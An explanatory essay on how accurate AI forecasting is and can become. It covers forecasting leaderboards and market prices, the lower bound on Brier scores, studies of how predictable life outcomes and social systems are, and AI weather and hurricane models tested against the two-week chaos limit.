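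Dominus reports that 442 of 527 entries lost to the market price they were shown, but the adjusted score uses a slightly tougher standard, the price from the day the forecasts were due. That price was ten days newer and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 instead of 0.084, so some of the 442 may have matched or beaten the older price. In a simpler comparison of published scores, 75% of leaderboard entries scored no better than a forecast that copied the older price, and 88% scored no better than one that copied the newer price. The newer price is the fairer standard for systems that can search the web, because they could have looked it up.

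Cassi's system compares its forecast with the market price and reconsiders when the two are far apart, a step that improved an earlier version's Brier score by nearly 0.01. But its August score was better than that of either market price, so unless it was lucky, it did more than copy the market.

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test, run on past rather than live US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and relied heavily on market trackers. In Good Judgment's example from September 2025, superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s. The cut happened, but a forecast of 100% improves on the Brier score of a 93% forecast by only about 0.005, and one correct call is little evidence of a lasting advantage.

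How much AI forecasters copy market prices matters most on questions with no market. People can already look up a price for who will win the next US election, but neither they nor an AI can look one up for whether a small charity will meet its target. Most models on ForecastBench seem to be much weaker without a price to start from, although the institute's own models in that comparison also lacked the searches and scaffolds that the best systems use.

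### Turning $35 into $2 million

The founder of one AI forecasting company told Alexander that its system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another founder claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them, though he says the stock-market result could be luck.

If the profits are real, they are evidence that the system does more than copy market prices, since a trader who agrees with every price has no reason to bet. But they are a poor measure of its accuracy. Suppose a trader finds contracts priced at 50 cents for events that really have a 55% chance, and bets a tenth of their money each time. Ignoring fees, growth at the expected rate would turn $35 into $2 million after about 2,200 bets, or ten a day for seven months. On those events, the trader's expected Brier score would be 0.2475, only 1% better than the market's 0.25.

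A trader also chooses which questions to answer. An AI can bet only where other people have made an obvious mistake, whereas ForecastBench and Metaculus score forecasters on questions they didn't pick. Alexander notes that an AI can also bet on hundreds of markets a week, while a person might need hours to find and study one. Profits therefore depend on accuracy, speed, the size of the bets and the weakness of the other traders.

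Selection is also a problem, because people whose bots lost money have less reason to mention it at a conference, and nobody knows how many people tried. The founder with the $2 million didn't expect to repeat that result, because the system had already made most of the easy profits and similar bots were competing for the rest.

Preseen took first place in Metaculus's Market Pulse, a tournament on financial questions, beating every human entrant. This is better evidence that AI does well in finance. In July, Alexander wrote that the best bots were perhaps slightly better than the best people in finance and slightly worse at everything else. In November, he claimed that AI equals or beats top humans. The live results support "equals" much better than "beats".

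### What parity changes by itself

AI is far cheaper and faster than superforecasters, even if it never becomes more accurate. FutureSearch's forecast about halving the rate of colds took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. A team of superforecasters would charge thousands of dollars and take weeks. In the autumn 2025 Metaculus tournament, the top 15 prize-winning bots cost about $1.40 per question.

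At that price, people can ask questions that wouldn't have justified hiring a team. Before giving, a donor can check how likely a charity is to meet its target, then ask again with a lower target or a later date. Researchers can cover many questions at once. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lets readers compare forecasts by experts and the Metaculus community with those of three AI companies, and read the AI systems' reasoning. De Neufville expects these uses to matter more than small gains in accuracy, because decision-makers need to explore alternatives and understand what would make an outcome more likely.

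The tests that suggest AI forecasts are as accurate as those of the best humans cover only some kinds of question. Many decisions depend on conditional forecasts, such as how a change in policing would affect crime. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested these about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to in November thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional forecasts. The institute is now using Freeciv, a strategy game, to study cause and effect, because researchers can replay a saved game with one thing changed and see what difference it makes.

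Forecasters also need questions that can be settled, because an accurate answer to a badly worded one may be of little use. Good Judgment found in trials that AI systems often wrote ambiguous questions on complex topics or assumed that data existed when it didn't.

If AI matches the best human forecasters, how much people benefit depends on what forecasts they use now. A government that already hires teams of superforecasters would mainly save time and money. In Tetlock's study, the typical political expert's forecasts were about as accurate as giving every outcome the same chance, so someone who relies on such an expert could get much more reliable forecasts without any further progress in AI.

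## How much of human affairs can be predicted at all

How far AI forecasts can surpass those of the best human forecasters depends on how much of the future is predictable. Premise 3 of the argument is that enough of it is. Any set of questions has a best achievable Brier score, which a forecaster can beat only by luck.

### The floor on the Brier score

Suppose an event has a true chance p of happening and a forecaster gives it a probability q. If it happens, the squared error is (1 − q)², and if it doesn't, the squared error is q². Weighting these by their chances gives:

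Expected Brier score = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² measures how far the forecast is from the true chance, and a perfect forecaster reduces it to zero. The term p(1 − p) doesn't depend on q, so it sets a floor on the Brier score that no skill can lower. The table shows this floor for three events and the score of a forecaster whose probability is 10 percentage points too close to 50% or, for the coin toss, 10 points off in either direction.

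| True chance | Floor | Score when 10 points off | Share of that score that skill could remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.26 | 4% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 99% | 0.0099 | about 0.02 (forecast of 89%) | 50% |

The floor limits how long AI forecasts can keep improving at their recent rate of about 0.016 a year. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports a score of 0.101 for the best model in October 2025. Six years of improvement at that rate would lower the score to 0.005. If only one question in 50 were as unpredictable as a coin toss, those questions alone would add 0.005 to the score, so the forecaster would have to be certain and right about all the others. If one question in five were that unpredictable, the floor would be at least 0.05, and the score would reach it at the recent rate in a little over three years.

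Superforecasters scored 0.081 on the same scale. Unless they were lucky, the lowest achievable score on those questions is no higher than that, but their score doesn't show how much lower it is.

### What a "true chance" is

The value of p depends partly on what a forecaster could know, though the formula treats it as a fact about the event. Suppose officials have counted the votes in a close election but haven't announced the result. An official who has the tally can give the winner a 100% chance, while a voter at home may have no better estimate than 50%. The floor for forecasts of the same announcement is then zero for the official and 0.25 for the voter.

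In 1814, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the position of everything in the universe and every force acting on it, and could do the necessary calculations. Nothing would be uncertain to it, so the floor on its forecasting error would be zero for every event.

Ordinary forecasters lower the floor in smaller steps. Suppose a voter finds a reliable poll that splits elections that looked like coin tosses into two equal groups, one where the candidate has an 80% chance of winning and one where the chance is 20%. The floor falls from 0.25 to 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. Irreducible uncertainty is the part of a forecast's error that no forecaster could remove with the information available at the time. An AI can get closer to the floor by weighing that information better and by finding facts that other forecasters overlooked, such as the Ethiopian results that Preseen's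 system read in Amharic, but it can't look up a decision that a president hasn't made yet.

Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, argue that nobody can measure the lowest error that predictions could ever reach, because nobody knows what data people will be able to collect or how powerful learning algorithms will become. They think researchers should say only how predictable something is with current data and technology. They also point out that the lowest possible error depends on the question and on how far ahead the prediction looks. For example, it is easier to predict how someone will vote at the next election than at the one two elections later.

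Good calibration doesn't reveal the lowest possible score either. Someone who saw only Anna's perfectly calibrated rain forecasts might conclude that rain was random and that no one could score below 0.21, but Carla scored 0.12 on the same days.

### Are the best people already near the floor?

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting. For that to hold, the lowest achievable forecasting error has to be high, and trained people have to be close to it already. If their error were still far above that minimum, AI would have plenty of room to outperform them.

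Narayanan and Kapoor base their prediction on the view that few real-world tasks are like chess, where a machine's speed at long calculations is decisive and a human partner can do little better than defer to it. But they don't measure the lowest achievable error in forecasting geopolitical events or how close people come to it, so their prediction rests mostly on a general view of human ability.

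The prediction is also imprecise. It compares AI with trained humans, particularly teams with "simple automated tools", and the people who made it admit that it isn't clear how much allowance to make for minor human failings such as poor calibration. That allowance matters, because Alur and colleagues found that a simple formula improved superforecasters' forecasts by pushing them away from 50%. The superforecasters can't have reached the limit of what is predictable if a formula with no knowledge of the events could improve their scores. Whether an AI that gained only this much would "meaningfully" outperform them depends on how that word is defined.

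### Markets against simple rules

Some evidence for a high floor comes from comparing prediction markets with very simple models. In *Prediction Without Markets*, Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010) studied more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and the opening weekends of 97 films. They chose events that happen often and have well-developed markets.

Their football model used only the home team's usual advantage and the two teams' recent records:

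Chance that the home team wins = 0.58 + (home team's win rate − visitors' win rate) / 2

If the home team had won 10 of its last 16 games and the visitors had won 6 of theirs, the model gave the home team about a 70% chance of winning. Goel and colleagues also converted the forecasts into predicted winning margins. They measured accuracy by root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error. For films, they used the number of screens and web searches to predict the logarithm of the takings.

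| Forecast | Home advantage or average film only | Simple model | Market | Market's lead over simple model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football, winning margin in points | 14.5 | 13.7 | 13.3 | 3% |
| Films, logarithm of takings | 1.90 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 6% |

In baseball, the market and the simple model were equally accurate to two decimal places. The football market was also only 1% more accurate than the average forecast of fans in an online contest. Goel and colleagues concluded that extra information brings steeply diminishing returns and that prediction may be severely limited.

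The percentages make the football market look weaker than it was. Measured by squared error, as in the Brier score, the simple model removed about 11% of the error left by forecasts based on home advantage alone. The market removed about 16%, nearly half as much again, but most of the error remained.

Film takings were much more predictable. The simple model removed about 87% of the squared error and the market about 88%. A simple rule may already capture most of what is predictable, so a small lead over it doesn't imply that the events are mostly random. Still, an error of 0.65 on this scale means the market was typically wrong by a factor of nearly two, and we can't tell from the study how much of that error a better forecaster could have removed.

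### Reeves and Alexander

Daniel Reeves, a co-author of the study, brought it into the debate about AI in July 2026, just after Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was a "great test case". Alexander reasoned that if AI levelled off at the human level in forecasting, it might do so in persuasion and research too, and he expected a decisive answer within two years.

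Reeves replied in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* that AI would become only slightly better than people at forecasting. He thinks most questions people care about are about as hard as predicting next month's weather, so a crude rule achieves most of the possible accuracy. His prediction covers only the next couple of years, and he makes no claim about a true superintelligence.

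Reeves also rejects forecasting as a test of AI's overall ability. He thinks AI will eventually far surpass people at most things, but not at forecasting. He compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. AI can't become better than people at Candy Land, but that isn't evidence about its other abilities. If he is right, Narayanan and Kapoor could be correct about forecasting and wrong about AI more broadly.

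In August, Alexander answered in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, giving AI about a 70% chance of going far beyond the best people. His main objection is that organisers design sport to be uncertain, using salary caps and draft systems to keep teams evenly matched because nobody would watch a game with an obvious winner. Geopolitics isn't designed this way. The best team in a league may have only a 90% chance of beating the worst, whereas a forecaster can be at least 99% sure that the United States won't bomb Canada next month.

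The scores support him on this point. In the sports data, the markets beat a constant 50% forecast by about 0.04 in Brier score. Metaculus's Pro forecasters beat it by 0.13, which left them with a score of 0.12. But these leads show how much uncertainty people have already removed, and the argument about AI depends on how much of the remaining 0.12 could still be removed. A set of questions with many easy cases like Canada would produce a large lead over 50% even if the best forecasters could not improve any further.

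Goel and colleagues anticipated the objection about sport and repeated the football analysis on the 37% of games in which a team with a winning record played one with a losing record. The gap stayed small, with errors of 13.0 and 13.2 points for the two markets and 13.5 for the simple model. These games were still between professional teams under a salary cap, so we can infer little from them about wars and elections. The film results answer the objection better, because nobody designs films to have unpredictable box-office takings.

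Alexander also suggests that some questions have almost no irreducible uncertainty, and that a genius who fully understood AI and economics might know whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. This claim seems too strong, because the answer also depends on laws, wars and investment decisions that people haven't made yet.

### Alexander's three anchors

Alexander then made three guesses, which he calls anchors, at how good a forecaster could possibly be. The guesses are on a Metaculus scale on which the professionals score about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. For each limit, he asked what probability an AI that reached it would give, on average, to an event that a good prediction market prices at 50% and that does happen.

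| Anchor | Assumption | Highest possible score | Average forecast when the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets | AI improves on the best people by as much as markets improved on simple models | 56 | 54% |
| Samotsvety | AI beats Samotsvety, a leading forecasting team, by as much as Samotsvety beats ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| Chess | The best forecasters are as far below perfection as the best chess players | 85 | 62% |

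The move from 50% to 54% is an average, and forecasts for individual events can move much further. Suppose an AI forecasts many events priced at 50%, giving half of them a 64% chance and the other half 36%. If it is calibrated, 64% of the events that happen will come from the group it rated higher. Its average forecast for events that happen is then 0.64 × 64% + 0.36 × 36%, or about 54%. An AI at the chess limit would typically move the price to about 75% or 25%.

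For a calibrated AI and events correctly priced at 50%, the Brier score follows from the average forecast, a, for events that happen:

Brier score = 0.25 − (a − 0.5) / 2

The three anchors give scores of 0.23, 0.22 and 0.19, which are 8%, 12% and 24% lower than the market's 0.25. Those gains would be valuable, and Alexander is excited by them, but most of the error would remain on the questions where people most need help.

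The recent trend would also end soon if the same percentages applied to the superforecasters' 0.081. An AI improving by 0.016 a year would then reach the limit five to fifteen months after matching them. This calculation is rough, because easier questions may leave more or less room for improvement.

The anchors are weak. Alexander says that he guessed some of the reference scores, that he relied increasingly on AI for his rough calculations, and that the scale is logarithmic, so equal steps don't represent equal progress. Two anchors also depend heavily on Samotsvety's score. Alexander took his figure of 50 from the team's own page about its record, and he calls that page something of an advertisement. One of his reviewers thought 40 was more realistic in messier conditions. A score of 40 would reduce the team's lead over the professionals from 15 points to 5, which would lower the Samotsvety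 anchor from 65 to 45. The chess anchor uses three times that lead, so it would fall from about 85 to between 50 and 55. Both would then be below the market anchor.

Chess is also a poor guide because both players see the whole board and nothing happens by chance, so better calculation can always find a better move if one exists. We therefore can't use the gap between human and perfect play to estimate how much of the uncertainty in politics is irreducible. The market anchor at least comes from forecasting, but we have no particular reason to expect AI's advantage over people to equal the advantage that markets had over a simple model in 2010.

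### 160 teams and 12,942 facts about each family

Researchers have also tested the limits of prediction by giving many teams the same rich data. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of one such test, the Fragile Families Challenge, which used a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Narayanan was one of the many co-authors, as was Duncan Watts, who had worked on the 2010 market study.

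The teams received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine through interviews, home visits and tests. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They could see the outcomes for half of the families and used them to build models that predicted the rest. This made the task easier than real forecasting, where no one has outcomes from the target year.

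The organisers scored the 160 valid entries on families whose outcomes the teams had never seen, using this measure:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions / squared error of predicting the average every time)

A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and always predicting the average scores about 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a model with four variables: the mother's race, marital status and education, and an earlier measure of the outcome.

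For yes-or-no outcomes, R² is the proportion by which forecasts lower the Brier score compared with always forecasting the base rate. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, which reanalyses the Challenge, reports that about 21% of the main caregivers in the training data had been laid off and 6% of families had been evicted. Always forecasting 21% for layoffs would score about 0.166, and an R² of 0.05 lowers that only to about 0.158. For evictions, the same R² lowers the score from about 0.056 to 0.054. An eviction forecast can therefore have a better Brier score than the superforecasters' 0.081 and still be of little use for finding the families at risk.

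The teams used many methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth. Combining the predictions didn't help much, and the size of an error depended far more on which family was being predicted than on which method was used. This makes it unlikely that one clever technique would have solved the problem. But every team lacked the same information and learned from the same few thousand cases, so the results don't prove that the outcomes were random. Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, told Princeton SPIA (2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables.

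### Why the predictions failed

To find out which it was, some of the same researchers talked to the families. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) describes 114 interviews with members of 40 families, many chosen because the child's grades, on a scale of 1 to 4, had been much better or worse than the best model predicted.

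| Child | Predicted grade | Actual grade | A possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | Took online classes in the basement that term and played video games |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | Had help from a neighbour and relatives that the survey didn't record |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | Had severe conflict with her mother, which the survey recorded only as "not very close" |

Another girl, Bella, had a happy childhood with two employed parents. Then her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. The death came after the survey at age nine, so the teams had no way to know about it.

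Lundberg and colleagues divide prediction error in a way that extends the formula for the Brier score:

Expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the variation among people who look identical in the data, and corresponds to p(1 − p). Learning error is the gap between the prediction and the true average for those people, and corresponds to (q − p)². Collecting data on more families reduces learning error but doesn't change irreducible error. Recording more facts about each family reduces irreducible error but can increase learning error, because there are more patterns the model could fit. With only 1,000 variables, a model that allows for every pair of them has 500,500 numbers to estimate, and the teams had grades for 2,121 children to learn from.

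We can't tell from the interviews how much each kind of error contributed. People can nearly always find a reason for a surprising outcome afterwards, and the researchers deliberately picked surprising cases. Many children may also lose a parent or play video games without their grades collapsing.

Yan and Rahal object that life outcomes have been shown to be hard to predict only with the data researchers currently have. They have a point about Lola and Hennessey, since a better survey could have asked about neighbours or family conflict. New kinds of data can also help. According to *Large language models predict cognition and education*, language models that read essays by people born in Britain in 1958 predicted cognition and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. But it is hard to imagine what anyone could have recorded before Bella turned nine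 that would have predicted her father's death.

The Challenge took place in 2017, before today's language models, which might reduce learning error by drawing on knowledge from outside the survey. The results also concern individuals, while many forecasting questions are about whole populations. A forecaster who can't tell which families will be evicted may still predict the national eviction rate well, because much of the luck averages out. It averages out less when a few people make the decision, as with a coup or a treaty.

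### Skill, luck and Twitter

In *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tested whether more data would help in a case where they already had a great deal. They predicted how far posts containing links would spread on Twitter, using data on the users, the content and how well the same content had done before. Forecasters rarely know this much about anything else. The best model in the study still explained less than half of the variation, compared with about a third for an earlier model.

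Martin and colleagues then simulated the spread of posts through an artificial network, where they could know everything in advance. Under some conditions, a perfectly informed forecaster could do much better than their real model. But small errors in estimating a post's appeal and small differences in appeal between posts each lowered the limit on accuracy substantially. They concluded that the practical limit was probably close to what they had already achieved, and even lower in social systems with less data.

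That conclusion depends on how closely the simulation resembles Twitter. More generally, the simulation shows that a forecaster may need almost perfect information to get near the theoretical limit. An AI that knows twice as much as a person about a protest movement could still be little better at predicting whether the movement will bring down a government.

### How to tell whether forecasters have reached the floor

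If AI forecasts stop improving, that will seem to support Narayanan and Kapoor's view but won't prove it, because the systems might lack data or training on past events might have reached its limits. If AI clearly and consistently outperformed teams of trained people, that would be much stronger evidence against their view than a plateau would be for it, because luck could not keep forecasting errors below the minimum they think is possible for long.

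Researchers could also test for the floor by averaging forecasts, without waiting for a plateau. Two forecasters who had reached the floor with the same information would both give the true chance, so averaging their forecasts would gain nothing. On Metaculus in spring 2026, small teams of the best bots appeared to do better than the top bot alone, which suggests that the individual bots could still improve. Researchers could average the Pros' forecasts with the best bots' in the same way. If the combination clearly beat both groups on new questions, neither group would have reached the floor, and the gain would give a minimum estimate of how much room for improvement was left.

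Until someone runs such a test, the evidence supports further gains in accuracy more strongly than a transformation. Even Alexander's most generous anchor removes only about a quarter of the error on toss-up questions. In both the market study and the Fragile Families Challenge, forecasts that used much more information than a simple rule were only slightly more accurate. Larger gains are most likely on questions where the deciding facts already exist and few people have looked for them.

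## What weather forecasting shows about better models and chaos

Weather is the best case we have for seeing how much a much better model improves forecasts when the future is only partly predictable. Meteorologists have studied the limits of their forecasts since the 1960s, whereas nobody can calculate the lowest possible error for forecasts of wars or elections. AI has also clearly improved weather forecasts in the past few years.

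### Why small errors ruin long forecasts

A weather forecast starts from an estimate of the current temperature, wind, pressure and humidity around the world. That estimate always contains errors, and the atmosphere is chaotic, which means that small errors grow exponentially. An initial error of δ that grows at a rate λ becomes δ × e^(λt) after time t. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) describes how long a forecast stays useful if people can tolerate errors up to a size Δ. For simple chaos, the useful lead time T is:

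T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

Suppose errors double every two days (λ is about 0.35 per day) and a forecast is useful until its temperatures are off by 3°C.

| Error at the start | Useful lead time |
|---|---|
| 0.1°C | 9.8 days |
| 0.01°C | 16.5 days |
| 0.001°C | 23.1 days |
| 0.0001°C | 29.7 days |

Each tenfold gain in measurement precision adds 6.6 days of useful lead time, so a thousandfold gain adds about 20. If measurements became twice as precise every year, that exponential improvement would increase the lead time only linearly, by two days a year.

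Short-range forecasts gain much more. Reducing the starting error to a tenth of its size also reduces the error four days ahead to a tenth, as long as the model itself is accurate.

### Lorenz's limit

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, a founder of chaos theory, gave a reason to expect a stricter limit. The atmosphere contains movements of every size, from gusts to weather systems thousands of kilometres across, and the small ones change faster. An error in the small movements soon spreads to slightly larger ones, then to larger ones still. Better instruments can confine the initial error to smaller movements, but from there it spreads to the next larger ones more quickly.

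*Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* explains why the total time is finite. Each time the scale halves, the time an error needs to reach the next scale up shrinks by a factor of 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. If the last step, to the largest scale, takes five days (a number chosen for illustration), an error that starts at the smallest imaginable scale needs:

5 + 3.15 + 1.98 + 1.25 + … = 13.5 days

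The first ten terms add up to 13.4 days. Observing details a thousand times finer would add ten more terms, which total only about three hours, whereas in the earlier example a thousandfold gain in precision added 20 days. Lorenz wrote that the range "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the rule that forecasts can't reach beyond about two weeks to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, although people often credit Lorenz. Charney's group found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. Lorenz's model left out important processes, as he later acknowledged. In more realistic models, the limit is about 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and beyond 20 in the tropics. Averaging many forecasts can preserve some skill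 for about 23 days. Two weeks is therefore a rough estimate for a single detailed forecast.

### A day per decade, then a day at once

Traditional weather models divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve the equations of physics for each cell. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that forecasts have historically gained about one day of lead time per decade, so a six-day forecast is now about as good as a five-day forecast was ten years ago. Computing power grew exponentially over the same decades, which fits the pattern of exponential inputs producing linear gains.

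The improvement looks much larger at a fixed lead time. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) shows that the US National Hurricane Center's errors in predicting a storm's position one to three days ahead fell by about 75% over roughly two decades.

AI weather models learn from past weather instead of solving the equations. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, takes the state of the atmosphere at two moments six hours apart and predicts the state six hours later, then uses its own predictions as input to forecast further ahead. Its successor, GenCast, produces an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts that forecasters can use to estimate probabilities. Newer systems have since overtaken both.

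*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) compares one of these systems, WeatherNext Cyclones, with GenCast and with the leading physics-based ensemble, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The measure is the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to quantities such as temperature by adding up the squared errors over every possible threshold. The table shows how much further ahead WeatherNext Cyclones could forecast at the same accuracy. The last column is its gain over ECMWF's ensemble divided by the historical pace of 2.4 hours a year.

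| Lead time | Gain over GenCast | Gain over ECMWF's physics ensemble | Years of progress at the historical pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 16 hours | 6.7 |
| 3 days | 15 hours | 26 hours | 10.8 |
| 5 days | 16 hours | 27 hours | 11.3 |
| 7 days | 17 hours | 30 hours | 12.5 |

The next improvement was smaller. WeatherNext 3, which Google released in September 2026, was about 5% better than WeatherNext 2 on upper-air measures, equivalent to about six hours of lead time. WeatherNext 2 was a little over a year old, so progress was still more than twice as fast as the historical pace. But part of the earlier jump came from a one-time switch from physics to machine learning.

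ECMWF now runs an AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, alongside its physics models. In a six-week comparison in summer 2026, Rasp and colleagues found Google's WeatherNext 3 about 10% more accurate on upper-air measures in the first week of the forecast. Google ran the test itself, and six weeks is a small sample.

The size of an improvement can also depend on which measurements researchers check the forecasts against. WeatherNext 3 lowered the error of short-range rain forecasts by up to 60% when Rasp and colleagues checked them against satellite estimates, 30% against American radar and 10% against rain gauges. The gauges are the fairer test, because the model had trained on those satellite estimates. Some of the gain comes from fresher data. The model takes in new satellite images and starts a new forecast every hour instead of every six, which adds two to three hours of lead time for rain forecasts.

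### A thousand forecasts for the price of a few

AI has sped up weather forecasting even more than it has improved its accuracy. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that its model produces a 15-day forecast in less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips. At that rate, one chip could produce a thousand forecasts in less than 17 hours, and a thousand chips could produce them in less than a minute.

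Large ensembles are most useful for rare events. If a storm has a 1% chance of suddenly becoming much stronger, the usual ensemble of 50 forecasts has a 61% chance of including none in which this happens. An ensemble of 1,000 would typically include about ten. Google began running 1,000 forecasts for each cyclone in 2026.

### Hurricanes

Hurricane forecasts are a good test because an independent agency scores them after each season. In tests on past storms from 2023 and 2024, five-day forecasts from WeatherNext Cyclones misplaced the storm's centre by an average of 230 km, compared with 335 km for GenCast and 370 km for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

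Google's model had a much smaller lead over human forecasters. In the 2025 Atlantic season, it was slightly more accurate than the National Hurricane Center's official forecasts of storm position from 12 to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific, it excelled from 48 to 120 hours ahead. The official forecasts beat nearly every other model. However, the official forecasters could see the output of many models, including Google's, so the comparison probably understates how much AI contributed.

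The model kept its lead in 2026. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reported in September that it was the most accurate source for storm positions so far that season, ahead of the official forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reported that in October the model predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models pointed towards Louisiana. Two seasons of live forecasts are strong evidence of the model's accuracy, though a single storm proves little.

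Hurricane forecasters also average several models, and Alet and colleagues found that adding WeatherNext Cyclones to such an average improved it substantially. Even the combined older models had evidently not reached the limit of what was predictable.

Predicting a storm's strength is harder. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models persistently underestimate it. Most of them learn from data too coarse to show the strongest winds near a storm's centre. WeatherNext Cyclones partly avoids this problem because it was also trained on records of nearly 5,000 storms, and it predicted strength better than a specialised American physics model. In 2025 the official forecasts were still better than the models at predicting when a storm would rapidly intensify.

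### Records and events without precedent

In October, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) reported in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that AI models that give probabilities clearly beat ECMWF's physics ensemble on extreme heat in every region and at every lead time, including when temperatures broke records. Several earlier studies had found physics models better than AI at forecasting record-breaking weather.

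The earlier studies had judged single best guesses, which put AI at a disadvantage. Suppose tomorrow's high has a 90% chance of being 35°C and a 10% chance of being a record 45°C. A model trained to minimise squared error will predict the average, 36°C, and miss the record if it comes. An ensemble would show 45°C in about one in ten of its forecasts. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) adjusted the scoring of single forecasts to allow for this, and also found that AI had more potential accuracy on records.

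In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau and Renard (2026), who are outside Google, tested the technique behind Google's recent models. It forecast storm positions better than ECMWF's physics ensemble for 90% of the 2025 storms they evaluated, but they found weaknesses in its forecasts of strength and in how widely its scenarios varied.

An AI model trained on many heatwaves may forecast one well even if it breaks the record by half a degree. But *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which AI models failed to forecast "gray swans", events unlike anything in their training data. If similar events have happened elsewhere, the models can sometimes compensate by learning from those, as one study found for Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024.

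### Testing the two-week limit

Scientists have underestimated data-driven weather forecasting before. Lorenz also studied analogues, which are pairs of past days with nearly the same weather. A forecaster who finds a close match for today can predict that the weather will change as it did then, but good matches are extremely rare. By one estimate, the method would need about 10³⁰ years of records. Today's AI models need only decades of records because they learn general patterns instead of matching the whole atmosphere. The estimate applied only to one method, and claims that people are already near the limit in other fields could be wrong in the same way.

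Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast to test the two-week limit. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast and compared it with the weather that followed. They calculated how to change the starting conditions to reduce the error, then repeated the process many times. The changes were mostly about the size of ordinary measurement errors.

With the improved starting conditions, the average error at ten days fell by 86%. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts optimised over 32 days, GraphCast stayed above the usual threshold for useful skill for 27.5 days and showed some skill for 33.

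The method needs to know the future weather to find the right starting conditions, so these were not real forecasts. Vonich and Hakim also tried adding the same average correction to every forecast, regardless of what happened after each date. That lowered the error by only 1–2%, so nearly all of the gain came from hindsight.

Some of the improvement also came from correcting GraphCast's own faults. When the researchers gave the improved starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, another AI model, its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. If the changes had only made the description of the real atmosphere more accurate, the two models' errors should have fallen by more similar amounts.

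A further problem is that AI weather models seem to lack the mechanism behind Lorenz's limit. In physics models, tiny errors at small scales grow very rapidly, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues found no such growth in typical AI models. They attribute this to the training data, which leave out small, fast movements. An AI model can learn the average effect of these movements on larger-scale weather without learning how they amplify errors.

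Their explanation implies that more detailed data could make forecasts worse. The version of Pangu-Weather that steps forward 24 hours at a time stayed useful for 9.3 days, while the version that steps forward one hour at a time stayed useful for 2.0. The gap could also arise because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps, which gives errors more chances to build up. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simplified artificial atmosphere, where models trained on every scale of movement at the shortest time step had errors about seven times as large.

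Vonich and Hakim argue instead that GraphCast's success in following the real atmosphere for a month suggests that small-scale errors may affect large weather systems less than Lorenz thought. They may be right, but GraphCast doesn't contain the small scales, so its success can't show how much they matter. The two-week limit is less certain than it was, but nobody has yet found a way to identify the better starting conditions in advance.

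### Which other fields resemble weather

Weather was unusually well suited to machine learning. Scientists have reconstructed the state of the whole atmosphere back to 1959 and earlier, which gives nearly 100,000 six-hourly snapshots, each with about a million points on the map. The reconstructions combine observations with a physics model, so the AI models trained on them depend on decades of earlier science. The laws of physics don't change from year to year, forecasters find out within days whether they were right, and predicting a hurricane's path doesn't change its course.

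Other fields share these advantages to different degrees.

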